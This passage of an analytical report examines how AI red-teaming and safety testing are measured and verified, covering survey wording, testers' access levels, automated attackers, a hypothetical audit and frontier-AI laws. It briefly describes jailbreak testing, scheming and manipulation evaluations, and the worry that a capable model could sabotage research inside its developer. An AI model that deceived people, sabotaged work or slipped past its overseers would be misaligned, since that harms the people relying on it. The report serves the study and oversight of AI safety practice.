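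| Applause, 2026 | Who performs "red teaming or safety evaluations" | Named, merged with a broader term | Practice, apparently assumed | No rate |
| Spisak and colleagues, 2024 | Gaps in safety tools and methods | Named as something members want | Neither | No rate |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | "Conduct adversarial testing or red teaming", in a tick-all list | Named, with a synonym | Practice | 14.2% |
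| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | "Evaluation of models/systems for vulnerabilities or harmful behavior (i.e., red teaming)", on a five-point scale | Named and loosely defined | Both | Shown only in a chart |

The last item's answer scale mixes policy with practice. The scale runs from "not applied" through "ad-hoc" use to "fully operationalized", meaning the company requires the measure for all its relevant models. A company that had red-teamed dozens of models without a formal rule would rank below one that had just adopted a rule.

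Smith and colleagues found that people with a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing as people without one. The ratio between the rates would be smaller. If 5% of people without a policy reported such testing, the rate among people with one would be about 43%, so more than half of them would still report none.

### How much the wording explains

None of these surveys assigned different wordings to respondents at random, which is the cleanest way to measure the effect of wording. Smith and colleagues' list allows a rough estimate, because the same people saw every item. Of those people, 14.2% ticked red-teaming, 25.4% audits and 30.0% bias testing. Between 30.0% and 69.6% would have ticked a single box covering any of the three. The lower figure assumes that everyone who red-teamed or audited also tested for bias, and the higher figure assumes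 that nobody did more than one.

Broadening the item would therefore add 16 to 55 percentage points. PwC's figure for model testing is at least 66 points above 14.2%. On this estimate, broader wording alone could explain from a quarter to more than four fifths of that gap.

Wording explains less of the difference between Smith and colleagues' 14% and Applause's 33%, since both surveys named red-teaming and gave the same synonym. The format may matter, because people tend to tick fewer items in a list than they would say yes to if asked about each one separately. But the choice of respondents could account for most of the gap. Applause surveyed people who write and test software, while almost a quarter of Smith and colleagues' respondents worked in product marketing, and people could qualify simply by using generative AI at work. If none of the marketers had red-teamed, leaving them out would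 raise the rate to 19%. If only half of the 303 respondents worked on products containing AI, and that half included all 43 who reported red-teaming, the rate among them would be 28%.

The same difficulty affects research on industry practice more generally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found the evidence scattered across studies of different roles and organisations.

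### Two questions for 200 firms

In a hypothetical sample of 200 firms that offer AI features, 40 (20%) had someone in the past year deliberately try to make a feature behave harmfully before its release.

A surveyor first asks a broad question, "Does your company test its AI for safety?" Of the 40 firms that did adversarial testing, 38 say yes, as do 72 of the 160 that did not. Some of those 72 check that their AI feature gives accurate answers, some rely on the tests that OpenAI or Google ran on the underlying model, and some have a policy that calls for testing. Few of them are lying, but their answers are false positives for adversarial testing.

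The surveyor then asks a narrow question: "In the past 12 months, did anyone deliberately try to make one of your AI features behave harmfully before customers could use it?" This time 34 of the 40 say yes, and the remaining six don't because they don't know about the work. Eight of the other 160 also say yes.

| | Broad question | Narrow question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, from the 40 firms that did the testing | 38 | 34 |
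| Yes, from the 160 that did not | 72 | 8 |
| Reported rate | 110 of 200 (55%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Share of yes answers that are correct | 35% | 81% |

The broad question identifies more of the firms that test, but the rate it produces is nearly three times the true one. When few firms test, false positives distort the rate more than missed testers do, because many more firms can give a false positive. Each percentage point increase in false positives among firms that didn't test adds 0.8 points to the reported rate, while each percentage point increase in the share of testers missed removes 0.2. The narrow question comes close to the true rate partly by luck, since its six missed firms and eight false positives nearly cancel out.

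A surveyor who knew the error rates could correct the result by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the difference between the share of real testers who say yes and the false-positive rate. For the broad question, this gives (55 − 45) ÷ (95 − 45), or 20%. The surveyor could estimate the error rates by calling back some firms from both groups and asking what they tested, when, and who did it.

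The sample is also big enough for an experiment on wording. If the surveyor gave each question to 100 randomly chosen firms, the expected difference would be 34 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

### When the sponsor sells testing

A low red-teaming rate is good for Applause's business. Its 2025 release had "Failure to Prioritize Testing" in the headline, and its *Testing AI in 2026* (2026) ends with an offer of help with red-teaming and evaluations. This doesn't make the 33% wrong, but it is a reason to look at the sponsor's other findings. In the same 2025 release, 61% reported that people grade the AI's prompts and responses, a finding that a company wanting to reassure customers could have led with.

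ITPro's article *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* took the sponsor's framing further, opening with the claim that only a third of organisations "employ adequate testing practices". Applause had counted individual respondents and asked them about one technique, so its survey did not measure how many organisations test adequately.

Applause recruited part of its 2026 sample from uTest, its own community of testers. People who test software for a living probably report more testing than others, so including them would probably raise the figure, while Applause, which sells testing, benefits from a low one. For 2025, Smith and colleagues, university researchers with funding from Google who don't sell testing, found a lower rate than Applause did. That comparison gives no sign that Applause pushed its figure down, but it is weak reassurance because the two samples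 differ.

The sponsor's interest may be clearer in the advice than in the numbers. Applause's 2026 report recommends structured red-teaming under the heading "What High-Performing AI Teams Do Differently", but it gives no figures comparing those teams with the rest. Spisak and colleagues include employees of Meta, IBM and HydroX AI, and their article lists safety tools and projects from all three companies.

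Consultancies have a similar interest in showing that companies are less prepared than they think. Reuel and colleagues reported that 9% of companies had reached the top level for organisational measures, such as governance and training, but only 0.8% for operational ones, such as red-teaming. They saw this as a gap between planning and execution, but their published scoring rules produced some of it. Organisational answers earned partial credit, so a company could reach the top level by choosing the best answer to half the questions and the second-best to the rest. Operational measures earned credit only once they were fully in place, so a company needed to have completed at least seven in every eight of its relevant measures to reach the top level, and one that was still rolling out all of them would have scored zero.

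## Measuring how much testing was done

A company that says it red-teamed a model may have spent an afternoon on it or several months. Comparing companies therefore requires some measure of how much testing each did, such as the risks covered, the time spent, the testers' access to the model, the number of queries they could send, staff, or spending. It also matters whether the testers examined the version that the company later released.

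In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked about all of these except spending. The table combines the companies' replies with the Institute's grading sheet.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access for outside testers | Model without safeguards | Safety filters off | Model without safeguards | No answer | No outside tests |
| Longest continuous access | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | No answer | No answer | No outside tests |
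| Query limits | Above public limits, but capped | Above public limits, but capped | Above public limits, but capped | No answer | No outside tests |
| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | No | No answer | Yes | No answer | No outside tests |
| Released the version last tested | Yes, according to the grading sheet | No, minor changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical safety staff | Teams, no number | No answer | Teams, no number | Teams, no number | "10+" |

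### Risks covered

The easiest measure to collect is the number of dangers a company looked for. The Institute searched each company's documents for evaluations in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (whether a model deceives people or works against their intentions) and manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered all five, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI covered four each. The Institute found no evaluation details for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai, apart from a cybersecurity benchmark score published by Z.ai, which the Institute didn't consider risk assessment.

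This count gives xAI and OpenAI the same score, although OpenAI did far more testing. For cyberattacks, xAI reported results from two benchmarks. OpenAI reported four sets of its own tests, as well as tests by three outside organisations. Its own tests included 15 simulated networks to break into and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software. xAI also got credit for testing for both scheming and manipulation with the same two tests, one of lying under pressure and one of telling users what they want to hear.

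The scores also depend on how the Institute divided the areas. If it had treated scheming and manipulation as one area, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta would all have scored four out of four.

Within one area, a company can give the model exam questions, ask experts to probe it, or run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. An uplift trial most directly tests whether a model makes people more dangerous. The Institute found no company that had reported a new uplift trial for its current model. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7.

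Companies also differ in how many attempts they give a model. On one set of security puzzles, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of GPT-5.5's 12 attempts succeeded, while Meta reported results on another set for from one to 30 attempts. A model that solves a puzzle on 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Two companies could therefore test the same model on the same puzzles and reach different conclusions.

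### Time

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks. Longer access allows slower work, such as building software to test a model on a multi-step task. Feffer and colleagues found that testers in a hurry tend to return to topics where harmful output is easy to get.

But the survey measured how long access lasted, not how much work testers did. METR's early access to GPT-5.5, for example, led to no direct evaluation. Eight people working full time for two weeks would put in 640 hours, and one person working occasionally might put in 20, yet both would count as two weeks.

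Hours of work would be a better measure, though they don't reflect the testers' skill. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. In such a test, an hour of a virologist's work is probably more useful than a day of a novice's, because the novice may not notice dangerous answers.

The timing of the tests also affects their value. Meta said outside testers finished before broad internal use, which the survey defined as many teams having the model for normal work. OpenAI said its outside testers finished afterwards. In the same reply, OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could plausibly sabotage research inside the company. That danger can arise before testing finishes if employees are already using the model. The survey covered only when the tests ended, though, so OpenAI's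 answer could mean that they overran by a day or that they hadn't started when broad internal use began.

### Access and query limits

The survey's access question had five levels:

1. Testers use the ordinary interface, with its safety filters on.
2. The company switches off the filters, though the model may still refuse requests because of its training.
3. Testers get a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions and has no training in refusing harmful ones, or a base model, which hasn't yet had the later training that makes a model a useful assistant.
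4. Testers can train the model further themselves, without safety checks on what they teach it.
5. Testers can read and change the model's weights or its internal activity.

OpenAI and Meta chose the third level, and Google DeepMind chose the second. Anthropic did not answer the question, but according to its system card, the UK's AI Security Institute received unreleased versions of the model and could read their full written reasoning.

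Testers' access to a model determines which attackers they can imitate. Testers with only the ordinary interface can imitate a customer, but not a thief who has copied the weights and trained the model to stop refusing.

Deeper access has drawbacks as well as benefits, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Testing an early model without safeguards can reveal dangers while there is still time to act on them. But the early model doesn't represent the safety of the finished product, and without its later training it is harder to use and may not show everything it could do. Testers can examine the complete system, with its monitoring and enforcement, only after release, when the public is already using it.

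The survey's third level therefore combines two very different kinds of access. A company that gave testers a clumsy base model would report the same level as one that built them a helpful-only model, although the testers with the base model might find far fewer problems.

The five levels also leave out what testers know about the safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK institute unpublished details, including the design of its monitoring system, and said this made weaknesses easier to find. A well-informed tester using the ordinary interface might find more ways past the filters than an uninformed one with deeper access.

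All three companies that answered the question about query limits said testers could send more requests than the public but still had a cap. None gave a number. The size of the cap matters most for rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 conversations on a subject, a tester who samples 1,000 such conversations at random has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. A 95% chance would take about 30,000. A skilled attacker chooses prompts deliberately and may need far fewer.

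Ten people typing by hand would not reach a cap of 10,000 requests a day, but a program could reach it within an hour.

### The version tested and the version released

Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version that went through their final round of safety evaluations. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes afterwards. It ticked the option for changes the company had described in the model's documentation, but commented that the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card hadn't mentioned them. It explained that it considered the earlier Gemini 3 Pro its last new flagship and had published a fuller report on that model. The option for undescribed changes seems more accurate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

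It is less certain what OpenAI answered, because the Institute's published survey repeats the comment about Gemini in OpenAI's column, evidently by mistake. According to the grading sheet, OpenAI released the version it had tested.

Further training can change how a model behaves, so a result for the released version is better evidence than a result for an earlier one. But the question of whether a company released the version it last tested covers only the final round of testing. OpenAI's outside testers worked on early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as candidates for release, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early snapshot can become obsolete once the developer improves the model or adds safeguards. A company could truthfully answer yes even if the last test was an overnight benchmark and its experts had spent their two weeks on a snapshot from the month before.

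If every test had to use the final version, a company would have to hold back a finished model for weeks while slow tests ran, or drop those tests. It seems more practical to accept results from earlier versions if the company names the version tested and repeats a sample of the tests on the final one.

### Before and after safeguards

Some companies test a model before adding safeguards, some afterwards, and some don't make clear which they did. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what six developers had published about models from 2024. They found detailed results for both states from only one, OpenAI, for its o1 model. (Bowen and colleagues work at FAR.AI, which OpenAI later named as one of its jailbreak testers.)

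Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities covered only the model with safeguards. Google reported that the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models but didn't say how often it refused, and reported no results with safeguards in place. Meta published a single sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for help with weapons, and didn't specify whether the model had safeguards. In a separate Meta study of cyberattacks, models described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. Alibaba had published a brief check of its finished model, and DeepSeek had published nothing.

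A result from one state is hard to interpret because a model can fail a dangerous task either by getting it wrong or by refusing it. Suppose Fenwick gives its finished model 100 problems in weapons biology, and it solves ten. It may have tried all 100 and got 90 wrong, in which case its ability is low. Or it may have refused 85 and solved ten of the 15 it tried. If the refused problems were no harder than the rest, the same model without safeguards would solve about 67. The score is 10% in either case, but the model would be far more dangerous in the second case if someone got past its refusals.

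Results from before the safeguards are also incomplete. They show roughly what an attacker could gain by removing the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to remove them. Bowen and colleagues describe what a developer could conclude from each combination of results:

| | With safeguards, the model refuses reliably | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, no dangerous ability found | Probably safe to offer online, and even to release the weights | Perhaps safe for now, but a more capable model will need better safeguards |
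| Without safeguards, dangerous ability found | Perhaps safe online with restrictions, but unsafe to release the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Even with both results, a developer can't be sure how much harm is possible. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

Developers may object that a "before" version often doesn't exist. If they train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, they would have to build a separate helpful-only model just for the tests. Ahmad and colleagues list this extra work as a disadvantage of testing without safeguards. The objection is reasonable from a small company whose model is far behind the leaders, but much weaker from a company that releases its weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the refusals away.

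The 2025 review is now out of date for some companies. In its report on Muse Spark, its 2026 model, Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards and as moderate or lower with them. The Institute's grading sheet also records tests of versions without the usual refusals at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Testing before safeguards are added therefore seems to have become more common among the leading American developers, although a company that mentions such a version hasn't necessarily published comparable results with and without safeguards.

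### Counting safety staff

If nobody reports testing hours, one possible substitute is the number of people working on safety. The survey asked companies to list their technical safety teams, distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, and report the number of full-time equivalents on each team, counting each person once. Distinguishing the two kinds of work was sensible because someone who improves a chatbot's refusals and someone who studies how future models might deceive people are both safety staff, but only the first is likely to affect the next release.

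Most companies didn't follow them. OpenAI listed eight "subteams and projects", from dangerous-capability evaluations to research on how models represent ideas internally, but didn't say how many people worked on each. Anthropic named four areas "and more". Meta named its teams, and Google DeepMind left the answer blank. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. Ranking the five companies by reported staff would therefore put Z.ai first, even though it is the only respondent that reported no outside tests.

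Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff at AI developers in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and argued that investment in safety roles looks negligible compared with the money spent on making systems more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

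That figure is a useful indication of scale but a poor measure of testing. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a "safety" role, which might include alignment research, red-teaming, policy, or trust and safety (handling abuse by users). If the count left out 300 trust-and-safety staff, adding them would raise the share to about 6%. If only 100 of the 373 people counted tested models, the share doing that work would be 0.9%. The average also hides large differences between companies. Mentat cites reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI.

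The percentage can change without any change in safety work. If the four companies hired 2,000 salespeople, the 3.4% would fall to 2.9% even if every safety researcher stayed. This is realistic, since the research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

Counting a company's job advertisements for red-teamers is no substitute for counting its staff, because advertisements reflect hiring plans. Epoch AI cautions that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

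Publications are another possible substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) set out to measure safety's share of each company's research and compare it with the companies' reputations. One objection raised online was that leading companies rarely publish work that makes their models more capable but are more willing to publish safety work. If so, the published share overstates safety's share of the research. Counting publications also misses routine testing, which may never lead to a paper.

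### Spending

Spending would in principle combine staff, outside contractors and computing in one figure. The survey had no question about spending, and the sums that companies volunteer usually cover other things. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned a $25 billion commitment by its foundation to curing disease and protecting society from AI's risks. It also mentioned $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health, but neither sum is a budget for testing OpenAI's models.

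Even a proper testing budget would be hard to compare between companies. A developer that pays a consultancy may spend several times as much as one that gets the same test free from a government institute. Spending can also fall because a company has found a cheaper method, which is increasingly to have AI models do the testing.

### When a model does the red-teaming

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. OpenAI said that red-teaming by humans is slow and hard to scale. In scenarios that weren't part of its training, GPT‑Red found a successful attack on an older OpenAI model in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

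A company that replaced most of its human testers with an automated system would report fewer hours and fewer staff, but might find many more weaknesses. Compared with the previous year's figures, its new ones would make it look as if it had cut back on testing. Adding the system's running time to the human hours wouldn't help, because many copies of the system can run at once.

Counting attacks has the opposite fault, since a program can produce thousands of prompts that differ by only a few words. Methods that combine people and programs make the amount of testing even harder to judge. Ahmad and colleagues describe a method in which people write an initial set of prompts and a program expands it. If an expert spent four hours on 50 prompts and a program turned them into 50,000, the exercise could seem small or enormous depending on whether the developer reported the hours or the prompts.

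Computing power is no easier to interpret. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for some of its largest runs of post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks both to train GPT-5.6 and to look for weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that computing power to count as testing.

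This double use also affects the results. Only 0.05% of one type of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement, but the model had been trained on attacks by GPT-Red, and an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. The figures for GPT-Red also come mainly from attempts to hijack a model with malicious instructions, so they don't show that a program could replace a virologist who judges whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI plans to continue using human and outside testers.

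For automated testing, the most informative details are probably the number of distinct scenarios, the definition of a successful attack, and the same attacker's success rate against an older model that others can test. A 1% success rate against the new model would be reassuring if the attacker had beaten the older model in most scenarios, but not if it had rarely succeeded against any model.

### Ranking two developers

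Suppose Fenwick and Harrow each hire outside testers for a new model. Fenwick's testers spend 900 hours testing it on biological weapons and cyberattacks, using the ordinary interface. Harrow's spend 400 hours on all five of the Institute's areas, using a helpful-only model.

| Measure | Fenwick | Harrow | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 900 | 400 | Fenwick |
| Risks covered | 2 | 5 | Harrow |
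| Average hours per risk | 450 | 80 | Fenwick |
| Access | Ordinary interface (level 1) | Helpful-only model (level 3) | Harrow |

A combined score would not settle the disagreement, because the ranking would depend on the choice of weights. Suppose a researcher scores each company on hours, risks and access level, each as a fraction of the highest company's figure. With equal weights, Harrow scores 0.81 and Fenwick 0.58. If hours get more than about 53% of the weight and the rest is split equally between the other two measures, Fenwick scores higher. Treating access levels as numbers is also arbitrary, because nothing shows that level 3 is three times as good as level 1.

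Which tests are more useful depends on what the reader is worried about. A business planning to offer the model to customers would learn more from Fenwick's tests, because they examined the safeguards customers will encounter, though only for two risks. An official worried about stolen weights would learn more from Harrow's, because Fenwick's model may have refused most of the dangerous questions. Only Harrow tested for manipulation.

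The following year, Fenwick replaces 600 of its testers' hours with an automated attacker and changes nothing else. Its total falls to 300 hours, so Harrow, still at 400, now leads on hours as well. But the automated attacker may find more ways past the safeguards than Fenwick's testers did the year before.

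## Checking developers' reports by audit and under law

The figures for how many hours Fenwick's and Harrow's testers worked come from the companies themselves. An auditor can look for evidence to support them, and a few governments have begun to require companies to publish some of that evidence or hand it over.

### What an auditor can examine

Test logs record each prompt, the model's answer, the time and often the model's version. Internal reports contain what testers told the company, including findings the company left out of its system card. Interviews can reveal that two people remember the same test differently. An auditor with access to the tested model can repeat the test.

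*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public documents rarely give exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The paper also describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Staff might mention such pressure in an interview, but a company is unlikely to disclose it in a system card.

### Auditing one claim

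Suppose Fenwick reports in its system card that eight outside specialists spent two weeks attacking its new model before release, and that 2% of their 1,200 attempts got past the safeguards.

The auditor first has to find out what the claim means. An "attempt" could be one prompt or a whole conversation, and a "success" could be a single forbidden detail or a full set of instructions. The auditor asks for the definitions that Fenwick wrote down at the time, because the company could otherwise pick convenient ones afterwards.

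The auditor then takes the logs from the server the specialists used, not from a spreadsheet the safety team prepared. The logs contain 1,500 attempts. The 300 missing from the system card were in Spanish and Arabic, and 60 of them succeeded. According to an internal report, the team left them out because it expected to fix the weakness before release. Adding those 60 successes to the 24 that Fenwick reported gives 84 in 1,500, or 5.6%.

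Next, the auditor checks the grading. Fenwick recorded 1,416 attempts as failures. The auditor rereads a random 200 of these and finds four in which the model gave real help. At that rate, about 28 of the 1,416 were actually successes, which raises the success rate to roughly 7.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 10%.

The auditor compares fingerprints of the weights to find out which version the specialists attacked. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The fingerprints don't match, because Fenwick trained the model for another ten days after the exercise. When the auditor repeats the 300 omitted attempts on the released version, only nine succeed, so Fenwick's fix had mostly worked.

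The auditor also interviews the specialists and Fenwick's engineers separately, and learns that two specialists left after three days, so the exercise took 66 working days of effort rather than 80. Finally, Fenwick sees a draft of the findings and can correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.

| Fenwick's claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eight outside specialists | Contracts, interviews | Correct |
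| Two weeks | Access records, interviews | Correct for six; two left after three days |
| 1,200 attempts | Server logs | 1,500 |
| 2% succeeded | Logs, internal report, regraded sample | About 7.5% |
| "The new model" | Fingerprints of the weights | An earlier version; the released one resisted most of the omitted attacks |

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Fenwick could have truthfully reported outside testing before release and two weeks of access. None of the problems in the table would have changed those answers.

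An auditor who checks only this claim won't notice that Fenwick never tested for manipulation. The auditor also can't decide whether eight specialists were enough without a standard to compare against.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 colleagues, proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security. They would also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

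The proposal covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and concentrates on those that keep their weights private. It leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models. An auditor would visit Fenwick, if its models were good enough, but not Marlow, the travel agency that uses Fenwick's chat model.

Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, and not just one model, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

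Audits can differ greatly in how much they rely on trust, so the proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. The table's last column applies the levels to Fenwick's claim and isn't part of the proposal.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 | Fenwick's claim |
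|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI | Reads the team's spreadsheet and runs a few tests |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Takes logs from the server and interviews the testers |
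| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company directly | Not yet feasible | Searches records of computing use for tests that Fenwick didn't mention |
| 4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible | Establishes that nobody forged or deleted logs |

The difference between the levels matters for any figure based on audits. A level 1 audit of Fenwick could have confirmed the 2%, because the spreadsheet would have contained the same 1,200 attempts as the system card. Someone who counted audited claims without noting the level would count that audit the same as one that found the 300 missing attempts.

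Access would depend on the level and on what the audit covers. It could include the inside of the model, the training process, governance records, staff, and data on how the company divides its computing power. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors might work at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise documents that the auditors couldn't read.

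To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming results on tests the developer had picked.

Each report would list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse once a change made one of its assumptions false. Fenwick's extra ten days of training would be such a change. Reports would share a common structure, with a redacted version for the public and the full text for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The common structure would make developers easier to compare, since an auditor who visited several companies could apply the same definition of an "attempt"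 to each.

### Objections to auditing

Audits are expensive, and the cost rises with the level. According to the proposal, automation will reduce some of the expense, and only the most advanced developers need the higher levels. The proposal also says that if only some companies take part, they will bear a cost that less careful rivals avoid. Passing an audit might help a company win customers or insurance, but only if customers and insurers demand one. Cost is therefore a stronger argument against voluntary audits than against compulsory ones.

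Companies may also object that auditors would see their secrets. Brundage and his colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms. The comparison works well for trade secrets but less well for records of how a model helped with a biological weapon, because a leak would help attackers and not just competitors. Strict controls can also weaken an audit. An auditor who can't copy Fenwick's logs or take notes would struggle to regrade 200 attempts.

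There may be too few qualified auditors. The proposal would accredit auditors and let small organisations combine their expertise in a single audit. But much of the existing expertise belongs to groups that already test models for developers, and a group that tested a developer's model couldn't credibly audit the developer's claims about that test. Fewer groups may therefore be available for any one audit than a list of capable organisations suggests.

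The last objection is that a company that pays its auditor can influence the findings. The proposal treats this as unsolved and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also recommends a body to oversee auditors that could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This is a more convincing safeguard than disclosure alone, because an auditor could lose its accreditation for pleasing its client. There is reason for caution about the paper's case for wide adoption, because some contributors work for organisations that could gain business from auditing, such as Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

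The closest precedents are government tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Those tests didn't check the companies' accounts of their own testing, so they can't show how often a system card would hold up under the same kind of checking as Fenwick's. The paper calls on leading companies to pilot level 3 audits first and level 4 later.

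### Three state laws

An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, and three American states have written one into law. All three laws apply mainly to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to assess the risk. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, how many, or on which version of the model.

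When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can publish this summary in a system card. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

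The law doesn't define red-teaming or evaluation, and it uses "assessment" without explaining it, so a company might argue that a desk study based on an earlier model's results counts as an assessment. In an analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

The subject matter is also narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The part on cyberattacks seems to leave out a model that helps a human hacker. Tests for political bias or for how a chatbot handles conversations about suicide fall outside the definition.

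Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a developer failing to publish a required document or failing to follow its own framework.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar to California's law. It uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and it also leaves the testing terms undefined. Unlike California's law, it requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". The governor signed an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

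The original New York bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of Financial Services may still add reporting and publication requirements, which could perhaps cover the number of tests or the version tested.

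Illinois kept the audits, and became the first state to require them when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and publication, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

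The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. Test logs would probably qualify. The law doesn't mention interviews or running tests on the model, and it allows the company to restrict copying and note-taking. An Illinois audit could therefore resemble either the first or the second level of the January proposal, depending on how the auditor and the company interpret "reasonably necessary".

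The company chooses its own auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards have barely begun to develop for frontier AI. The law restricts payment and ownership ties, but it creates no body to accredit auditors or inspect their work.

### The European code of practice

The European Union asks for much more testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers whose models pose "systemic risk". DLA Piper (2025) notes that EU law presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing the code is voluntary, but these developers must comply with the EU's AI Act and show that they do, either by signing or in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026, according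 to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies that sign must evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They must consider four dangers in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must do a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and lighter tests at other points in its life.

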